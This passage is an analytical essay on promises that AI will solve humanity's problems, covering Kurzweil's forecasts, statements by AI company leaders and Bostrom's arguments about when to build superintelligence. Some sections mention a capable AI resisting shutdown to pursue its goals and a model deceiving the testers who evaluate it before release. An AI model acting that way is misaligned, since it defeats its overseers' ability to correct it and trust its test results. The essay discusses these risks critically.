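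Kurzweil himself questioned whether copying a mind would save anyone from death. He imagined that someone scans his brain while he sleeps, builds a perfect copy, and tells him in the morning that his old brain is no longer necessary. He would object, because he would still be there. Then he imagined surgeons replacing his neurons with artificial ones a few at a time. He would feel like the same man throughout, yet the result would be the same as if someone had made the copy and destroyed the original. Kurzweil pointed out that living bodies constantly replace their own particles too, and left the question open. The philosopher Susan Schneider is more pessimistic in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026). She warns that after enough enhancement, "the person who remains may not even be you", and that people may end their own lives this way without knowing it.

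Of the three claims that advocates make for AI, Kurzweil's is closest to sufficiency, the claim that AI is enough to solve humanity's problems. He says that the singularity is coming, because each step towards it is some company's next product, and that it will overcome disease, scarcity and ageing. He does not say that humanity will perish without it. He acknowledged in 2001 that engineered germs and self-replicating nanobots could do terrible harm, but expected constructive uses to prevail.

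### Computers and AI

In 1999, Kurzweil made his best-known forecast, that AI would match human abilities by 2029. He recalls a conference at Stanford where the experts agreed that this would happen but on average expected it to take a hundred years. Their forecast was much less accurate than his, since AI systems in 2026 already do much of the intellectual work they placed a century away. Kurzweil has kept to 2029, and by 2024 he was saying that most people expected it sooner.

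Some details of the 2001 essay have also held up well. Kurzweil wrote that by the second decade of the century, computers would learn by reading and be able to model what they had read. He also saw that once one machine had learned a skill, engineers could copy that skill to any number of others.

The forecast has held up better than the reasoning behind it. Kurzweil said on Science Friday that he had based the date on his graph of computing power, which he now called "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". In 2001, his key finding had been that the line was not straight. The figures he gave run from 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 to 135 billion, an increase of about 19 quadrillion times (he said 75 quadrillion). Over the 81 years he mentioned, that is one doubling every year and a half. This growth is remarkable for any technology, but it is ordinary exponential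 growth, and slower on average than the yearly doubling he saw in 2000.

At 135 billion calculations per dollar, $1,000 buys 1.35 × 10¹⁴ calculations, about 1/150 of what Kurzweil had forecast for 2023. Much of this gap may exist because his 2001 projection counted a simple operation used in neural networks, which he thought was at least 100 times cheaper than a conventional calculation.

His estimate of the computing power needed for human ability has moved much further. On Science Friday he put it at about a trillion calculations per second, one 20,000th of his 2001 estimate for the brain. By his own figures, that much computing cost less than eight dollars in 2024, so the graph cannot explain why 2029 would be the right year. He wrote in 2001 that hardware is necessary but not sufficient, and he had no comparable graph for software. He found scanning the human brain and copying its design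 the most compelling route, whereas today's leading systems learned mainly from enormous amounts of text.

### Bodies

In the same essay Kurzweil wrote that recreating and enhancing human bodies would be easier than recreating minds, but so far the opposite has happened. Hopewell observes that Kurzweil's successes are mostly in computing, while his forecasts about biology and medicine have tended to be too early. Admirers such as Metatrends, in *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, credit him with 86 per cent accuracy, a figure that comes from his own 2010 assessment of his predictions. Even if the figure is right, it rests largely on predictions about computers, so it is weak evidence for his forecasts about ageing.

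Researchers are working on parts of what he describes. Gefen (2026) reports in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* that some are trying to make damaged cells young again by partly reprogramming them, and others are developing drugs against mechanisms of ageing. Most of this work is still in cells, animals or small early studies on people, and much of it targets particular diseases of old age rather than ageing itself.

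The claimed gain of four months a year is hard to find in official statistics. Life expectancy at birth in the United States was about 79 years in both 2014 and 2019, and 78.4 in 2023, according to the National Center for Health Statistics. Four months a year would have added three years between 2014 and 2023. The pandemic and drug overdoses account for part of the shortfall. Kurzweil is also talking about the most health-conscious people rather than the average, but he would then need separate evidence about them. Their yearly gain would also have to triple between 2024 and 2032, or grow by about 15 per cent a year.

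Kurzweil makes the claim more sharply in Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, where he writes that "your risk of dying will not go up as you get older". An adult's risk of dying within the year normally doubles about every eight years of age. To offset that, medicine would have to cut the death rate at every adult age by about 8 per cent every year. Rich countries have usually managed one or two per cent. AI could speed this up, but the rate of improvement would have to rise severalfold within six years, and trials and regulators would also limit the pace.

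Hopewell notes that even researchers who share Kurzweil's hope expect it to be fulfilled later than he does. The longevity campaigner Aubrey de Grey gives it roughly even odds of happening by the middle or late 2030s, and the geneticist George Church has suggested 2050. The gerontologist S. Jay Olshansky considers dramatic life extension implausible in this century.

### Energy and economic growth

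Kurzweil said in 2024 that solar cells had become 99.7 per cent cheaper since 1975, and that the energy people get from sun and wind was doubling every four years and at that rate would meet all of humanity's needs in about ten years. The fall in price is real and very large, but the date is much too early even on his own assumptions. Ten years of such growth multiplies the supply by nearly six, so sun and wind would already have to provide about 18 per cent of all energy. In 2024 they supplied roughly 15 per cent of the world's electricity, but electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so their share of the total was about 3 per cent. Reaching 100 per cent from there would take five doublings, or twenty years, and only if growth never slowed while people rebuilt their power grids, factories and heating systems.

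He was further off about the economy as a whole. In 2001 he wrote that its underlying growth rate would double about every decade. Starting from the 3.5 per cent a year that he gave as the official "speed limit", growth would have reached 14 per cent by 2020 and nearly 20 per cent by the mid-2020s. No large economy grows nearly that fast. He also expected share prices to rise strongly over the next several years, but in America they kept falling until late 2002.

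Computing can improve quickly while the economy grows slowly, because an economy's growth is an average of the growth of its parts, weighted by how much people spend on each. If computing makes up 5 per cent of spending and grows by 50 per cent a year, while everything else grows by 1 per cent, the whole grows by about 3.5 per cent. For growth to take off, people must spend a larger and larger share of their money on the fast-improving part. That depends on the elasticity of demand, or how much more of something people buy when its price falls. The economist John Quiggin discussed this point in a 2005 review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. He republished the review in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) because he thinks the same analysis applies to current claims about AI and growth.

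William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize in economics, turned this reasoning into tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). If a singularity is near, people should be shifting their spending towards information goods as they become cheaper. Machines should be replacing workers so easily that the owners of capital receive a growing share of income, and productivity growth should be accelerating. Nordhaus found that capital's share had been growing but productivity growth was not accelerating, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. His data predate the AI advances of the 2020s, so they cannot show what the newest systems will do. The tests are still useful because they measure wages, prices and output rather than the speed of chips.

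Kurzweil's forecast for work draws on a 2023 report by the consultancy McKinsey, according to a review from the Cato Institute. The report found that existing technology could automate tasks that take up 63 per cent of working time in developed economies. Kurzweil argues that half of this replacement could be complete by 2030 if adoption is quick, while McKinsey expects it to take until 2045. Both forecasts start from the same estimate of what machines can do, and the fifteen-year difference comes from different assumptions about how soon people will use them.

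## What the heads of AI companies promise

The heads of AI companies promise much of what Ray Kurzweil predicts, including an end to most diseases. Unlike him, they also decide what to build and when to release it. They disagree about how much people must do to achieve these benefits. The investor Marc Andreessen asks the least of people and attaches the fewest caveats to his promise, so his manifesto is a useful baseline for comparing the others.

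### Andreessen's manifesto

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) lists problems that people have solved with inventions, such as darkness with electric light and pandemics with vaccines. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" and expects it to prevent deaths from causes including car crashes, pandemics and "wartime friendly fire", but he gives no dates.

He argues that new products lower prices, people spend what they save on other things, and the extra demand pays for more invention. He calls this combination of technology and free markets the "techno-capital machine", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Nick Land. In his account, AI supplies the ideas, and energy is needed to carry them out. If both become cheap enough, he expects all physical goods to cost as little as pencils.

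Andreessen thinks people's main task is to build AI and not slow it down. He writes that AI can save lives "if we let it", and he calls deaths that AI would have prevented had it not been delayed "a form of murder". He counts the precautionary principle, "risk management" and "trust and safety" among the bad ideas he is fighting.

He qualifies the promise in one passage, where he writes "We are not Utopians" and says he wants to take people as they are and improve things at the margin. He also rejects the belief behind techno-salvationism that people lack the ability or the will to solve their own problems. "We have the will", he writes, and he thinks people will always be the masters of technology. He sees AI as a better tool for capable people, so the manifesto is a less clear case of techno-salvationism than its tone suggests.

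### Altman: intelligence and energy

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, predicts in *The Intelligence Age* (2024) that triumphs such as "fixing the climate", founding a space colony and discovering all of physics will eventually become commonplace. He writes that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", though it could take longer. Two to three thousand days from the date of the essay would be between March 2030 and December 2032.

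He bases this on the success of deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data, which improves predictably as companies add computing power. He expects AI systems to become good enough to help build their successors and to speed up every science. In *Three Observations*, a post from February 2025, Altman made the argument more exact. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the value to society of steadily rising intelligence is "super-exponential". With *I* for intelligence, *R* for resources, *V* for value and *k* for a constant, this means:

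I ≈ k log R

V grows faster than e^(cI), for any constant c

Altman argues that each tenfold increase in spending adds the same amount of intelligence but multiplies the value by a larger and larger factor. He therefore sees no reason for exponentially rising investment to stop soon. Researchers have good evidence that models improve steadily with scale, but the value will grow as Altman describes only if people can put each further gain in intelligence to ever greater use.

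In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". He expected AI systems capable of original insights in 2026, robots that could do tasks in the real world perhaps in 2027, and abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s. He described two processes that would speed each other up. AI would accelerate AI research, so that a decade of work might take a year or even a month. People would build the first million humanoid robots, which would then mine, drive trucks and run factories to produce more robots, chip plants and data centres. He suggested that by 2035 people might go from solving high-energy physics one year to starting to colonise space the next.

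Altman gives people more to do than Andreessen does. He wants them first to solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably acts on what people collectively want in the long run, and then to make superintelligence cheap and keep any person, company or country from controlling too much of it. He leaves it to society to set "broad bounds" on how people may use it. He also wants far more chips and power stations. In *Abundant Intelligence* (September 2025), he wrote that with ten gigawatts of computing power AI might "figure out how to cure cancer", though someone would still have to treat the patients. Or it might figure out how to tutor every student on earth, and he argued that the world should build enough computing power to avoid having to choose.

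### Hassabis and Zuckerberg

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has often summed up the company's mission in two steps: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. Taken literally, "everything else" includes war and poverty, but the slogan has no date and leaves out what anyone else must do. Hassabis is more specific about medicine, and told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in 2025 that the end of disease was within reach, maybe within the next decade or so. He favours what he calls root-node problems, where one solution makes it possible to solve many other problems. His main example is AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein shapes give researchers a starting point for studying thousands of diseases.

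In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter from July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta wanted to give everyone their own. He said it would help people pursue their goals, create things and be better friends. He contrasted this with a plan he attributed to others in the industry, in which a central system automates all valuable work and people live on what it produces. He called the rest of the decade the decisive period for choosing between these paths.

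Zuckerberg names few of humanity's great problems because he expects progress to come from individuals pursuing their own aims with better tools. His approach avoids the question of whose idea of what is good a superintelligence should follow. But it helps less with problems such as climate change, where each person can benefit from actions that collectively harm everyone.

### Amodei's compressed century

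Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published the most detailed of these statements, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024. In it, he asks what could happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that works alone for days or weeks and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could come as early as 2026.

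Amodei expects AI to do the work of a biologist, including designing experiments and directing people or robots to carry them out. He estimates that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, happen about once a year and drive more than half of progress in biology. He thinks a shortage of talent holds these discoveries back, and notes that scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria for some 25 years before anyone realized it could edit genes. If AI made such discoveries ten times as often, biologists would make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into a single year, because experiments take time and some depend on the results of others.

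From this he guesses that doctors could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases and cure most mental illness, and that people could live to 150. He also guesses that cancer deaths and new cases could both fall by 95 per cent or more. He supports the cancer forecast by noting that the death rate has fallen by about 2 per cent a year for decades. At that pace it would drop by 64 per cent in 50 years and by 87 per cent in 100, but a fall of 95 per cent would take 148 years. The trend supports his more modest phrase, "elimination of most cancer", but to reach 95 per cent, AI would have to do more than compress a century of progress at the present pace.

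Amodei is less sure about poverty, because corruption and weak institutions limit what a clever plan can achieve. He thinks perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" is economic growth of 20 per cent a year in the developing world, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in the same period. Starting from his figure of $2,000, such growth would take the full ten years to reach about $12,400, which is close to China's level. If the population also grew by 2.5 per cent a year, income per head would reach only about $9,700 in that time, and catching up would take longer.

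He makes no such forecast for peace. He sees "no strong reason" to think that AI favours democracy and peace, since it can help both sides in a conflict and is well suited to propaganda and surveillance. He proposes that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of chips, use AI to gain military superiority, and share the benefits of AI with countries that support the coalition. Governments would have to adopt this policy and make it work. As for jobs, he expects that the present economic system will eventually stop making sense, and says nobody has yet worked out a good replacement.

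### A dangerous passage

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei turned to what could prevent this future. He compared humanity to an adolescent about to receive "almost unimaginable power", and called the transition a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away, and found it "deeply unclear" whether political and social systems were mature enough for it. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he was optimistic only if AI leaders and governments were candid with the public and took the threats more seriously.

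At that point he wanted AI companies to take voluntary precautions and governments to pass limited rules while they gathered evidence. By June he thought they had that evidence. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, points to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how seriously AI could threaten computer security, and warns that biological dangers may follow soon. He calls for binding regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Developers would have to have their most advanced models tested and audited, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed. Amodei now treats regulation as necessary for getting the benefits of AI, while Andreessen treats it as an obstacle to them.

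### "Relics of the past"

Amodei made his medical promise more often, and eventually more boldly, in the second half of 2026. The News International's *Anthropic’s CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026) reported an August post in which he said AI could help cure most human diseases within five to ten years. Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026) reported that he repeated the forecast in September, after Claude found a molecular machine that might offer a new way to edit genes. According to Sina's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026), he added the condition that researchers use AI at every stage of developing a treatment.

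On 10 November Anthropic began marketing its shares to investors with a video. In it, Amodei predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (Constantin 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). He continued, "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles". In their letter to the same investors, the founders more cautiously described AI as "potentially curing" such diseases.

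Amodei had given a similar date in 2024, when he wrote that his medical forecasts might come true in 7 to 12 years on "an aggressive AI timeline", which meant between 2031 and 2036. "Less than a decade" from November 2026 also ends in 2036, but he no longer called the timeline aggressive. He had also become bolder about what would happen by then. In 2024 he expected some rare cancers to persist, thought existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse, and listed heart disease among the conditions for which treatment would improve. He hoped then that today's children would one day think of disease as people now think of smallpox, and by 2026 he was forecasting this for four diseases.

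Amodei was less definite about the date in another recent video, quoted in Torres (2026), *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap*. He made the same comparison with smallpox but gave the time as "five years, ten years, fifteen years, I don't know exactly". TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said a week earlier that AI could eventually make death a choice.

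Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible. Other experts told reporters that AI could help greatly but that long clinical trials rule out a complete cure by then. Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* reports the same objection from pharmaceutical executives. Amodei had answered part of it in 2024, arguing that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect the benefit, whereas regulators approved the first covid vaccines, which worked well, in nine months.

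This is a good answer for a drug that quickly cures people who are already ill, but a weaker one for a drug that prevents Alzheimer's. Even if the preventive drug works perfectly, researchers must wait for enough untreated people in the trial to become ill, unless they find a reliable early sign of the disease. A successful trial also doesn't eliminate a disease. Amodei himself estimates that five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, about half of the health benefits would still not have reached the poorest countries.

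### Which claims they make

The table gives the words that best show whether each statement claims AI will be enough (sufficiency) or only that it will help greatly if people do their part (contribution).

| Statement | Deciding words | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, 2023 | "we can invent technology that will solve it" | Sufficiency, for material problems |
| Hassabis, DeepMind's mission | "solve everything else" | Sufficiency |
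| Altman, 2024 | "will eventually become commonplace" | Sufficiency, for climate and science |
| Amodei, 2024 | "will need to do their part" | Contribution |
| Altman, June 2025 | "(and good governance)" | Contribution |
| Zuckerberg, 2025 | "helps you achieve your goals" | Contribution |
| Amodei, January 2026 | "deeply unclear" | Contribution, with the human part in doubt |
| Amodei, June 2026 | "the collective action needed to meet the moment" | Contribution |
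| Amodei, November 2026, quoted by Constantin | "will be relics of the past" | Sufficiency, for four diseases |

Altman's 2024 essay is the hardest to classify. He predicts that people will fix the climate, which suggests that AI will be sufficient, but he also writes more modestly that with enough intelligence and energy "we can do quite a lot". He comes close to claiming that AI is necessary when he says it will help people make advances "that we couldn't have figured out on our own", but he is referring to some future discoveries, not humanity's survival.

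None of these men repeats I. J. Good's claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine. Andreessen comes closest. He believes that societies must grow or die and that only technology can keep them growing, but he means technology in general. Amodei contradicts the idea that AI is necessary, at least for health. His compressed century is progress that human biologists "would have achieved" anyway, and he thinks they would probably learn to cure or prevent most mental illness within 100 years without AI. One likely reason these leaders don't call advanced AI necessary is that they expect it to arrive regardless, and someone who calls the transition "inevitable" has little need to argue that humanity requires it.

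Amodei went from saying in 2024 that AI would contribute to saying in 2026 that it would be sufficient, a smaller change for medicine than it would be for his other subjects. In the essay he argues that medicine is unusual because people generally use a drug once companies have developed it. If he is right, most of the benefit of a medical discovery follows from the discovery itself. He says nothing similar about poverty or peace, and he does not promise a cure for either in the remarks to investors quoted above.

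### Whether the hedges matter

All these leaders qualify their promises, except Hassabis in his slogan. A qualification matters if removing it changes the promise. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman writes that with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance), we can theoretically have anything else". Without the words in brackets, intelligence and energy would be enough, but as written, the promise also depends on people first achieving good governance. They have pursued it for thousands of years, and its absence helps to explain many wars and famines, so it is a large part of the problem that AI is supposed to solve.

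In his essay, Altman says far more about robots and data centres than about how people might govern themselves better, so a reader can easily miss how much depends on better governance. The blogger thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, complains that Altman is trying to persuade people that everything will be fine when, by default, it will not be. Altman does call for solving the alignment problem and making superintelligence widely accessible, but he describes these as goals and does not explain in the essay how to reach them.

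Amodei's 2024 promise is more than a truism, despite its condition "if everything goes right", because he treats each problem separately and says where he expects AI to help less. He also calls for regulation. If a regulator can block a dangerous model, powerful AI may arrive later, and so may the cures. Amodei accepts some delay in return for a better chance of a good outcome, even though this could hurt his own company. According to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*, he has also warned about misuse, economic disruption and the loss of human control alongside his medical forecasts.

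In the video for investors, the condition "if we do this right" applies to the sentence about miracles. The sentence about the four diseases is qualified only by "I think", which expresses some doubt but doesn't specify what the cures depend on. Yet his essays imply at least four conditions: powerful AI arrives soon, people keep it under control, it finds the cures, and patients receive them in time. As an invented example, if each condition has an 80 per cent chance of being met once the earlier ones are, the chance of meeting all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. A forecaster who accepted those figures would have to say that the diseases will probably still be here.

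## The argument for rescue and for haste, premise by premise

The company leaders' statements are mostly forecasts. A forecast that superintelligence will cure diseases does not show that anyone should build it, because it might also kill everyone. That conclusion needs an argument, and philosophers and economists have worked on most of its parts. In its strongest form it has six steps:

1. Humanity suffers grave losses every day and runs a continuing risk of catastrophe.
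2. It will not end these losses and risks in time without superintelligence.
3. Superintelligence could end them.
4. People can make the risks of superintelligence itself small enough.
5. Therefore people should build superintelligence.
6. They should build it soon.

The four premises support building superintelligence if "small enough" means smaller than the losses and risks it would remove. The argument for building it soon needs a further premise, that waiting would do more harm than the extra safety is worth.

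People who defend AI in public often use a shorter version. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, traces it through six chains of reasoning from five speakers. The speakers start from threats such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change, and argue that superintelligent AI could neutralise them. They conclude that AI is more likely to save humanity from destroying itself than to destroy it. This version leaves out the premise about AI's own risks, and AI's ability to remove other threats doesn't show how likely it is to destroy humanity.

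### Deaths and catastrophes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long a leading voice on the danger of human extinction, gives a strong defence of the first premise in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He writes that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Humanity also faces some existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or permanent damage to its prospects, and he expects new technologies other than AI to increase it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will probably die within months.

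The comparison fits individuals better than it fits humanity. About 62 million people die each year, but more are born, and humanity goes on. Only the existential risk threatens humanity as a whole, and nobody can measure it the way statisticians count deaths. Much of the risk people usually cite also comes from AI itself. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that many longtermists consider AI the leading source of existential risk this century. If they are right, the largest share of the risk comes from the proposed remedy, and only the rest is a reason to build it.

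The premise that humanity will not solve these problems in time is most convincing for ageing. No one has ever stopped it, and a person of eighty cannot wait for another century of ordinary research. The premise is also plausible for nuclear war, since governments have had the bomb since 1945 and have not found a way to give it up.

But "in time" can mean very different deadlines. An eighty-year-old may have ten years, while humanity may have centuries if the yearly risk is low. Other remedies may arrive first. Bostrom accepts that specialised AI or ordinary medicine might produce effective treatments for ageing. He writes that if people became confident that such treatments would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to delay superintelligence for fifty years, because most people could expect to live to see it. The premise also assumes that people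 won't change course on war and climate change, though they still could.

### What "could" leaves out

Bostrom expects superintelligence to cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. He also thinks it could advise leaders on the likely consequences of major decisions, help countries coordinate to avoid war, and counter new biological weapons. These claims about what superintelligence could do are hard to dispute, given how it is defined. Whether more ability would solve these problems in practice depends on what keeps them unsolved.

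The same ability could create new dangers. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, warn that superintelligence might discover a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build once someone has invented it. Preventing its use could require extreme new forms of global agreement and surveillance. So even a superintelligence that did exactly what its makers wanted would not automatically eliminate the risk of catastrophe, because people would still have to agree on what to do with its discoveries.

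Some advocates would leave that problem to the machine as well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers their reasoning as a possible objection to its own case. On this view, people need to work only on alignment now, because they can use an aligned superintelligence to solve everything else. The paper replies that many problems need preparation before superintelligence arrives. For example, if a small group already controls the first superintelligence, it may be too late for everyone else to ask it how to share power fairly.

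### Using AI to make AI safe

The claim that people can make the risks small enough has two main defences. The first is that the danger may be smaller than many people fear. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* discusses doubts about leading arguments for existential risk from AI. A prominent argument of this kind holds that a capable AI would seek resources and resist shutdown whatever its final goal, because doing so helps with almost any goal. But a flaw in an argument for danger is not evidence of safety. The paper also concludes that if speculative future threats are less likely than people thought, then poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes, which does not help the case for rescue.

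The more common defence is that AI will help to solve the problem of controlling AI. Until advanced AI exists, Bostrom suggests, safety researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once it exists, they could examine the real system, test it in confined conditions and use its abilities for safety research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". He supposes that progress would be very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then back to its earlier pace for several years, before becoming very slow as researchers ran out of manageable problems.

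The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks such plans are circular. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) makes this objection to the tests that companies run on their models before release. The results are meaningful only if the model is not deceiving its testers, but whether it is able and inclined to deceive people is part of what the testers need to find out. Safety research done by AI has the same difficulty as Good's proviso, since people would have to trust the machine's advice on how to control it.

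The reasoning is not circular if people can check the machine's work without trusting the machine. A mathematician can verify a proof without knowing its author's motives. Researchers might also begin with systems too weak to deceive them, use those to check slightly stronger ones, and continue upwards. This works only if each check is reliable, because an error missed at one level can spoil all the later ones. A proof is also much easier to check than a claim about how a powerful system will behave in untested situations. The defence is therefore a reason to expect some help from AI, but it does not show how much risk will remain.

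The people who build AI systems do not claim that the risk is already negligible. Häggström cites a 2023 interview in which Dario Amodei put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent.

### Why "build it" does not mean "build it soon"

A calculation with invented figures shows how large a risk might be worth taking, and why the answer does not settle when to take it. In this example, humanity without superintelligence faces a 0.2 per cent risk of a final catastrophe every year. A successful launch removes all of this risk at once and for good, while a failed launch is itself a final catastrophe. The launch has a 10 per cent chance of failing today, and ten years of safety work would reduce that to 7 per cent.

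| Choice | Calculation | Chance that humanity survives the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Never launch | 0.998¹⁰⁰ | about 82% |
| Launch now | 1 − 0.10 | 90% |
| Launch in ten years | 0.998¹⁰ × (1 − 0.07) | about 91% |

Launching now is better than never launching if the chance of failure is below about 18 per cent, which is within Amodei's range. If the chance is 10 per cent, humanity should build superintelligence, but it does better still by waiting ten years. Someone can therefore accept all four premises and the conclusion that people should build superintelligence, and still reject haste.

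The advantage of waiting is small, and different assumptions would reverse it. Waiting ten years is worthwhile only if it brings the launch risk below about 8.2 per cent. If the background risk were above about 0.33 per cent a year instead of 0.2, launching now would be better even though waiting would still cut the launch risk to 7 per cent. Anyone who argues for haste therefore needs to estimate both how quickly safety is improving and how dangerous the world is.

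Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, gives the general rule. Let *s* be the chance that a launch at a given moment would succeed, and *b* the background risk per year. It pays to keep waiting while

(yearly increase in *s*) ÷ *s* > *b*.

In the example, *s* rises from 0.90 to 0.93 in ten years, a relative gain of about 0.33 per cent a year, more than the background risk of 0.2 per cent. Binder also shows that if the background risk never falls below some fixed level, humanity should launch eventually, however dangerous the system is. Such a risk makes extinction certain in the end, so any chance of escaping it is better than none. This strongly supports building superintelligence at some point, provided that nothing else can remove the risk, but it doesn't determine when.

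Binder's model also shows why the people who decide may launch too soon. If the yearly background risk is *b* and launch risk falls by a constant fraction *r* each year, the best time to launch is when launch risk has dropped to *b* ÷ (*b* + *r*). With a background risk of 0.1 per cent and safety work that cuts launch risk by 10 per cent a year, that is about 1 per cent. But a government cares about its own survival, which is less secure than humanity's. If it thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed each year (an invented figure), the same formula gives a launch threshold of about 9 per cent. A new safety technique that cut launch risk from 12 to 8 per cent could then make matters worse, because the government would launch at 8 per cent but would have waited at 12.

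### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom had separated speed from safety long before. In *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), he calculated what humanity loses by being slow to settle other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. He estimated that advanced technology could use each star to power 10⁴² calculations per second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore support

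10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at a time.

If each simulated life lasts a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives. Even if only biological humans count, and ten billion live around each star, the loss is more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible should put safety first whenever it conflicts with speed, even though these figures seem to make speed more important than anything else. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people could delay or hasten technology by decades at most. A delay of a decade out of a billion years loses a hundred-millionth of the total, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

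This reasoning counts it as a loss when possible people never exist. Many people reject that and hold a "person-affecting" view, on which what matters is how things go for people who exist or will exist anyway. Bostrom argued that someone with this view has more reason to hurry, because people alive today will benefit from humanity reaching the stars only if they live long enough. They must weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age while they wait.

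### People now alive

Bostrom worked out the person-affecting case in his 2026 paper. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now increases life expectancy when

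(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure assumes that people value a year of life many centuries from now as much as next year. Bostrom also tries a modest discount rate of 3 per cent, so that each year counts for 3 per cent less than the one before. At that rate, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years and 40 are worth about 18. The limit drops to 44 per cent, which is still high but less than half the original figure.

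He then asks when to launch. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after it, *p*₀ the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. Without discounting, the best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no time at all if this is negative. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the results. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and safety work reduces it by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the wait is 9.4 years. Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour a short wait, since researchers either finish most of the work quickly or achieve too little to justify the deaths in the meantime.

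One of the assumptions makes these waits too short. To get an average of 40 remaining years from a constant death rate, Bostrom sets that rate at 2.5 per cent a year. That would be more than 200 million deaths a year, over three times as many as his own figure of 170,000 a day implies. Most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now, so fewer people would die during a short delay than the model predicts. With a realistic death rate of 0.75 to 0.9 per cent, the best wait in the first case is about ten years instead of eight months. The difference is smaller when safety improves quickly. If researchers halve the risk every year, the wait rises from 2.6 years to a little over four. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers, but his conclusion that the best delays are usually modest depends partly on the death rate he chose.

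Even with realistic death rates, people now alive have more reason to hurry than humanity as a whole does. In the invented example above, waiting ten years raised humanity's chance of survival from 90 to 91 per cent. At the present rate, about 620 million people, nearly 8 per cent of everyone alive, would die during those ten years. An average person would have about an 84 per cent chance (0.92 × 0.91) of surviving both the wait and the launch, against 90 per cent if the launch happened now. Waiting is still very slightly better for a healthy 20-year-old, who has less than a 1 per cent chance of dying in the next ten years.

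Bostrom recognises such conflicts of interest. He argues that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off should move faster. He thinks the effects of people's concern for one another roughly cancel out, since a grandmother may prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake while they may want to hurry for hers.

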